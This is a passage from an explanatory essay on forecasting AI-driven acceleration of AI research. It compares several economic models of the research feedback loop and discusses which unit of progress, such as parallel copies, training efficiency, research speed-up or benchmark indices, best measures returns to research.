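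Tadepalli points out that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out efficiency. The two models also differ in whether tasks recur. In his model, the company needs the same kinds of task done repeatedly, so more AI labour on them can keep helping until human-only tasks become the limit. In the apple-picking model, each apple can be picked only once. Routine coding and monitoring of experiments are closer to recurring tasks, while the search for better algorithms is closer to picking apples.

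### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the two feedback loops earlier, return to a single number for capability. They use the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Instead of converting the score into workers, they ask how much research effort rises with each extra point. Progress accelerates if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

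(growth in efficiency per unit of growth in research effort) × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

They set the first to 1, because training efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They set the third to 6.5, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no evidence about the second, so they calculate that it would need to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%.

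They then make a rough comparison with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude, which is a gain of about 9% a point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only part of research.

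But an average over 16 points might not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

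The paper also offers an indirect way to estimate this link, which again relies on the substitution assumption. It treats capability as a multiplier on the quantity of AI labour, with each index point counting as 16% to 35% more labour. A doubling of effective compute is then equivalent to one to two doublings of AI labour, close to the range of estimates behind Forethought's conversion. By this method, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, even at the top of the range.

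A single score can also mislead if AI improves only at some kinds of research. Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the method would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", and distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy.

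In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop in which AI becomes more efficient to run, similar to efficiency in Tadepalli's model. The strengths of their loops add up, so a strong loop can make up for a weak one, whereas in Tadepalli's model the weaker one determines the outcome. The two results mostly describe different time spans. Cunningham and colleagues' condition applies only at a given moment. In Tadepalli's equations, both kinds of improvement can also help at any given moment, and one of them determines the outcome only after software has improved a great deal.

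| Model | What capability is | What more copies of a weaker system can do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | an equivalent number of workers | match any better system | speed-up from a better model, and p |
| Tadepalli | share of research tasks AI can do | help only through those tasks | growth in efficiency, task share and research input |
| Cunningham and Shetty | how deep an improvement AI can find | find nothing beyond their reach | budget at which AI and humans make equal progress |
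| Cunningham and colleagues | score on an index | left open | research effort gained per index point |

The last approach needs the fewest assumptions about how researchers' ability and number combine, but it only describes the range in which someone has measured the effect. Tadepalli's approach needs more assumptions but can use historical data.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish, including research spending on staff, experiments and running AI. They would also like a randomised trial to measure how much researchers' productivity rises with extra capability. A cheaper proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. The answer for twice the researchers would give p, and the answer for twice of both would give λ, provided that λ applies to the whole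 research input. These answers would be opinions, and they would cover only additional researchers of the present kind. To estimate what better researchers are worth, the survey would also need a question about replacing the current AI system with the next one while keeping the number of copies the same.

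## Which unit of AI progress is the most natural?

A modeller can describe the same software improvement as more parallel copies, less compute to train a model, less compute to run it, faster thinking, better research taste or faster research. The choice of unit cannot by itself change whether progress accelerates, but a forecaster who measures returns in one unit and applies them to another can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

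### What a change of unit leaves alone

With computing power for experiments fixed, the law of motion is

pace = constant × L^p × S^(−β)

Suppose each doubling of software supplies q doublings of research labour, so that L is proportional to S^q. Then

pace = constant × S^(pq − β)

Progress accelerates if pq > β. Since r = p/β, this is the same as qr > 1. When software counts as parallel copies, q is 1, which gives the familiar condition r > 1.

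Now replace S by U = S^k. If k is 2, one doubling of S is two doublings of U. The difficulty exponent becomes β/k, so the measured returns become k · r. But each doubling of U supplies only q/k doublings of labour. The condition for acceleration is now

(q/k) · (k · r) > 1

and k cancels. If q was 1 in the old unit, the exponent linking software to labour is 1/k in the new one.

Before its final adjustment, Forethought's estimate of r was 1.7, measured in parallel copies. Forethought counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies, so the same estimate is 0.85 in training efficiency. In this unit, progress speeds up if r exceeds 0.5, because each doubling of software supplies two doublings of labour. Comparing 0.85 with 1 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that progress slows down. Multiplying 1.7 by 2 would also be wrong, because it would count the gain in capability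 twice.

The table expresses Forethought's median case in four units. In that case, r is 1.2 when progress is measured in copies, λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Each row converts all software progress into one unit. The serial speed row, for example, converts every improvement into the increase in thinking speed that would be equally useful.

| Unit | Measured returns | Returns needed for acceleration | Increase that makes research 10 times as fast |
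|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 1.2 | 1 | 2,150 times |
| Serial speed | 0.72 | 0.6 | 100 times |
| Training efficiency | 0.6 | 0.5 | 46 times |
| Research taste or research speed-up | 0.36 | 0.3 | 10 times |

Returns are 20% above the threshold in every row. A number of doublings means little without a unit, as the last column shows. If software has no ceiling, progress becomes ten times as fast after 66 doublings of copies, or 33 doublings of training efficiency.

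Published estimates of r are often in different units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists several in one table, including Forethought's 1.2, measured in parallel copies, and Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, measured in training efficiency. Converting between units can reverse a conclusion. Ho and Whitfill's correction for growing computing power lowers their language-model estimate to about 0.63, which looks like a slowdown. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of workers, 0.63 becomes 1.26 in parallel copies, which is an acceleration. The same conversion raises their estimate for OpenAI from about 0.32 to 0.64, still below the threshold of 1. Forethought's other downward adjustments would reduce both converted figures.

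The derivation fits Tadepalli's point that the technology level "has no natural units", so researchers can estimate only the ratios of its exponents from data. But his equations suggest one unit that isn't an arbitrary choice. If k equals β, the difficulty exponent becomes 1, and in the long run software is proportional to cumulative research, adjusted for crowding. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^(r − 1), whatever the values of p and β. With r at 1.2, each doubling raises the pace by 15%. The unit is hard to use in practice because adjusting past research for crowding requires knowing λ.

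### Changes of unit that do matter

The derivation covers only units that are powers of one another. It does not cover replacing a quantity with its logarithm, which can change the forecast completely.

Erdil and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a unit. The law of motion is appropriate when exponential growth in research input is expected to eventually produce exponential growth in the technology. A modeller with a series X, such as a record of efficiency, should therefore use whichever of X, its logarithm or its exponential is expected to grow this way.

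The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year while research input has grown exponentially, so by this rule the technology level should be an exponential function of the index. Using the index itself would make the returns to research look close to zero, and the result would be arbitrary because the index has no true zero. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, so a 10% rise in the score has no fixed meaning. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, so it can go into the law directly.

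The rule cannot be used to choose between X and X², since both grow exponentially if either does. It also assumes that the law is right. One of the AI Futures modellers has pointed out that, in suitable units, the law predicts a straight line on a log-log plot of software efficiency against cumulative research. A line that bends or flattens is evidence that the law does not fit, though it may also reflect a ceiling on progress or a poor measure of research. A modeller who chooses the transformation after seeing the data can straighten almost any curve, and a good fit would then be weak evidence for the law.

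### Comparing the candidates

A unit that suits the feedback loop may be hard to measure, and measurements in an easier unit may need to be converted before we can use them to draw conclusions about research.

| Unit | Closes the loop without a further exponent? | Measurable now? | Depends on λ? | Meaning above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | yes, by definition | only partly | yes, for gains in speed and capability | an equivalent number, which real workers might not match |
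| Training efficiency or effective compute | no | yes, but estimates differ widely | no | clear only within one approach to AI |
| Running cost at fixed capability | yes, for added copies | yes, from prices | no | only for levels that AI has already reached |
| Serial speed | no | yes | no | clear |
| Research taste | no | only by opinion so far | no | clear as a multiplier, unclear in standard deviations |
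| Research speed-up | yes | roughly | no | clear if people can still estimate the human pace |

Parallel copies have a serious weakness as a unit because the number of copies depends on λ. If λ is 0.4 instead of 0.6, a system that makes research ten times as fast counts as 100,000 times as many copies instead of 2,150, even though the system is the same. The equivalent gain in serial speed is still 100-fold, and the gain in taste is still tenfold.

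Training efficiency has the longest record, and estimates of its growth are similar, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold a year, but they inferred this from the prices of open models, which reflect the cost of running the models rather than training them.

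Other methods give much higher rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, finds the models that reached each of several capability levels with less training compute than any earlier model. It fits a trend to each level and combines the trends using subjective weights. By this estimate, the compute required falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. One of the AI Futures modellers, using the Epoch index, got between 8- and 30-fold a year depending on which models he included, and took tenfold as his median.

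These differences are larger than most disputes about λ. If research staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives 1.3 for a threefold annual improvement and 4.7 for MIRI's figure. MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. This may be easier than advancing the frontier because developers can learn from existing systems. Using it could therefore overstate the returns in a software intelligence explosion.

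Training efficiency may not have a single value at a given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Suppose the advantage of a new design grows with the square root of training compute. A company that trains with 100 times as much compute would then get ten times the efficiency advantage from the same design, without any new research. Under the law of motion, that gain would count as the result of researchers' work, but it would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. This may explain why the lowest estimate in Tadepalli's average, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is so far below the others.

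Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Measuring this progress in effective compute means converting better data into an equivalent number of extra chips. But a new set of mathematics problems might help a model greatly with mathematics and hardly at all with choosing experiments, so the equivalent number of chips depends on which test the researcher uses.

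The cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability avoids some of these problems, since when it falls, the same budget runs more copies. Prices are public, but researchers have to correct them for the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The main limitation is that this measure can't be used to value a new capability, because there is no earlier cost to compare it with.

Tadepalli's average also gives equal weight to running efficiency and training efficiency without converting them to a common unit. If a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings only a twofold gain in running efficiency, which is the low end of Forethought's range, the training-based estimates should count for only half as much. His efficiency returns would then fall from 1.07 to about 0.87.

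The research speed-up is arguably the most natural unit for the feedback loop itself. Its value does not depend on how software is measured, because replacing a software measure S with S^k multiplies the pace of progress by k both with and without AI. The speed-up is the ratio of the two paces, so it stays the same. It also requires no assumption about how many ordinary workers could replace a better one.

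But a speed-up is a property of a whole company, since the same AI system will help more where chips are plentiful and less where experiments are the bottleneck. It also cannot replace the other units in historical work, because most past data relate efficiency to the number of researchers. Using those data to forecast the effect of better AI still requires a conversion factor.

### What modellers prefer

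Davidson and Houlden chose parallel copies as their unit, which let them compare r directly with 1, although they acknowledge that converting better thinking into copies requires "speculative assumptions". Their Forethought paper also uses training efficiency to estimate how far software is from its limits, and reports its results in years of AI progress at the recent rate.

That last unit is easier to picture than a number of copies, but it depends on an assumption about how much of past AI progress came from software. Forethought credits software with half, so making three years of AI progress in one year through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. If software had accounted for only a third, the same three years would require nine. Davidson has said that Lifland's alternative definition of a year of progress is reasonable and that either definition would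 work.

In his analysis for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses effective compute for a practical reason. To predict how much progress would follow in the first year after AI automates AI research, he estimates how much faster research on algorithms would go than it did when humans did it, which "somewhat naturally gets you progress in units of effective compute". Past progress is already recorded in that unit, so a year of research at five times the old pace gives five years' worth of gains.

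Davidson has described a case in which effective compute would be misleading. Forethought's paper says that a major paradigm shift might bring enormous progress without a large increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this was impossible by definition, because the increase in effective compute is the extra compute the old methods would have needed to match the more capable system.

Davidson replied that the answer depends on which paradigm's scale is used. If each doubling of compute under a new approach improves a system as much as a thousandfold increase does today, a ten-billion-fold gain in effective compute on today's scale would be about a tenfold gain on the new one. The reader also raised the possibility that no amount of compute would let the old methods match the new ones, in which case the gain on the old scale would be infinite.

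As long as both scales work, this is a change of unit with k at about 0.1. The condition for acceleration would stay the same if the modeller also changed the link to labour, so that a doubling on the new scale was worth about 20 doublings of copies instead of two. But all the historical estimates of returns come from the old paradigm. In practice, nobody would know how much research each doubling on the new scale required until researchers had worked with the new methods for some time.

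The AI Futures modellers use effective compute as a stand-in for general capability. One has written that they would like to interpret it as abstract "capability" or as something like the Epoch index. They convert the historical trend in time horizons into a trend over effective compute, then extend it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

Effective compute therefore serves mainly as a scale of measurement in the model. Replacing it with its square would change nothing if the modellers also refitted the curves for coding and taste. They wanted to add other ways of estimating the compute needed for an Automated Coder, but did not have time before publishing the model.

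The same modeller argues that addressing the most important uncertainties about the speed of AI progress requires splitting "cognitive labor" into separate skills, because a shortage of computing power may limit coding more than research taste. On this view, a single count of effective workers leaves out the most important information, since two companies with equal counts could progress at very different speeds if one had mostly coding ability and the other mostly research taste.

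### Whether capability has a scale at all

A more radical objection is that nobody has a good scale for AI capability in general. Test results can show that one system is better than another, but not how much better. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four.

To build the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI assumes that a system's score on each benchmark follows a particular S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and uses that curve to convert scores into distances between systems. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Progress can also appear to speed up if benchmark developers start to include more of the tasks that new systems are good at, even when the systems are improving no faster than before.

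Time horizons have real units, but it is unclear how much more capability a longer horizon represents. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single release would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. The release added 1.3 doublings of the horizon, which is large but not absurd. A possible explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, so each doubling might represent a fairly constant step in difficulty.

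The logarithm of the time horizon follows the Epoch index closely. The index seems to show steady improvement and the time horizon explosive growth largely because they use different scales. A forecaster cannot tell which description is right by looking at either curve.

Money might be a better measure, since the amount a company would pay for a better system is well defined even if the system's capability is not. A company could ask how much of its research budget it would give up to keep the new system instead of the old one. The answer would measure the system's value to that company at current prices, but a modeller would still have to work out how much the system would speed up research.

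The objection is more damaging to effective compute, when modellers use it to represent general capability, than to the research speed-up. The law of motion depends only on how much faster research goes, and "twice as fast" means the same thing at every level of capability. Research taste has the same advantage when it is measured as progress per experiment, but loses it when converted into standard deviations, because there is no population above the best human from which to define a further standard deviation.

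But forecasts have to go beyond the speed-ups measured so far, and then the choice of scale matters again. Suppose an index has risen by 15 points and research has become twice as fast. At least two forecasts fit that observation. If each further 15 points doubles the speed, research will be eight times as fast as it was originally after another 30 points. If each 15 points instead adds the same amount of speed, it will be only four times as fast.
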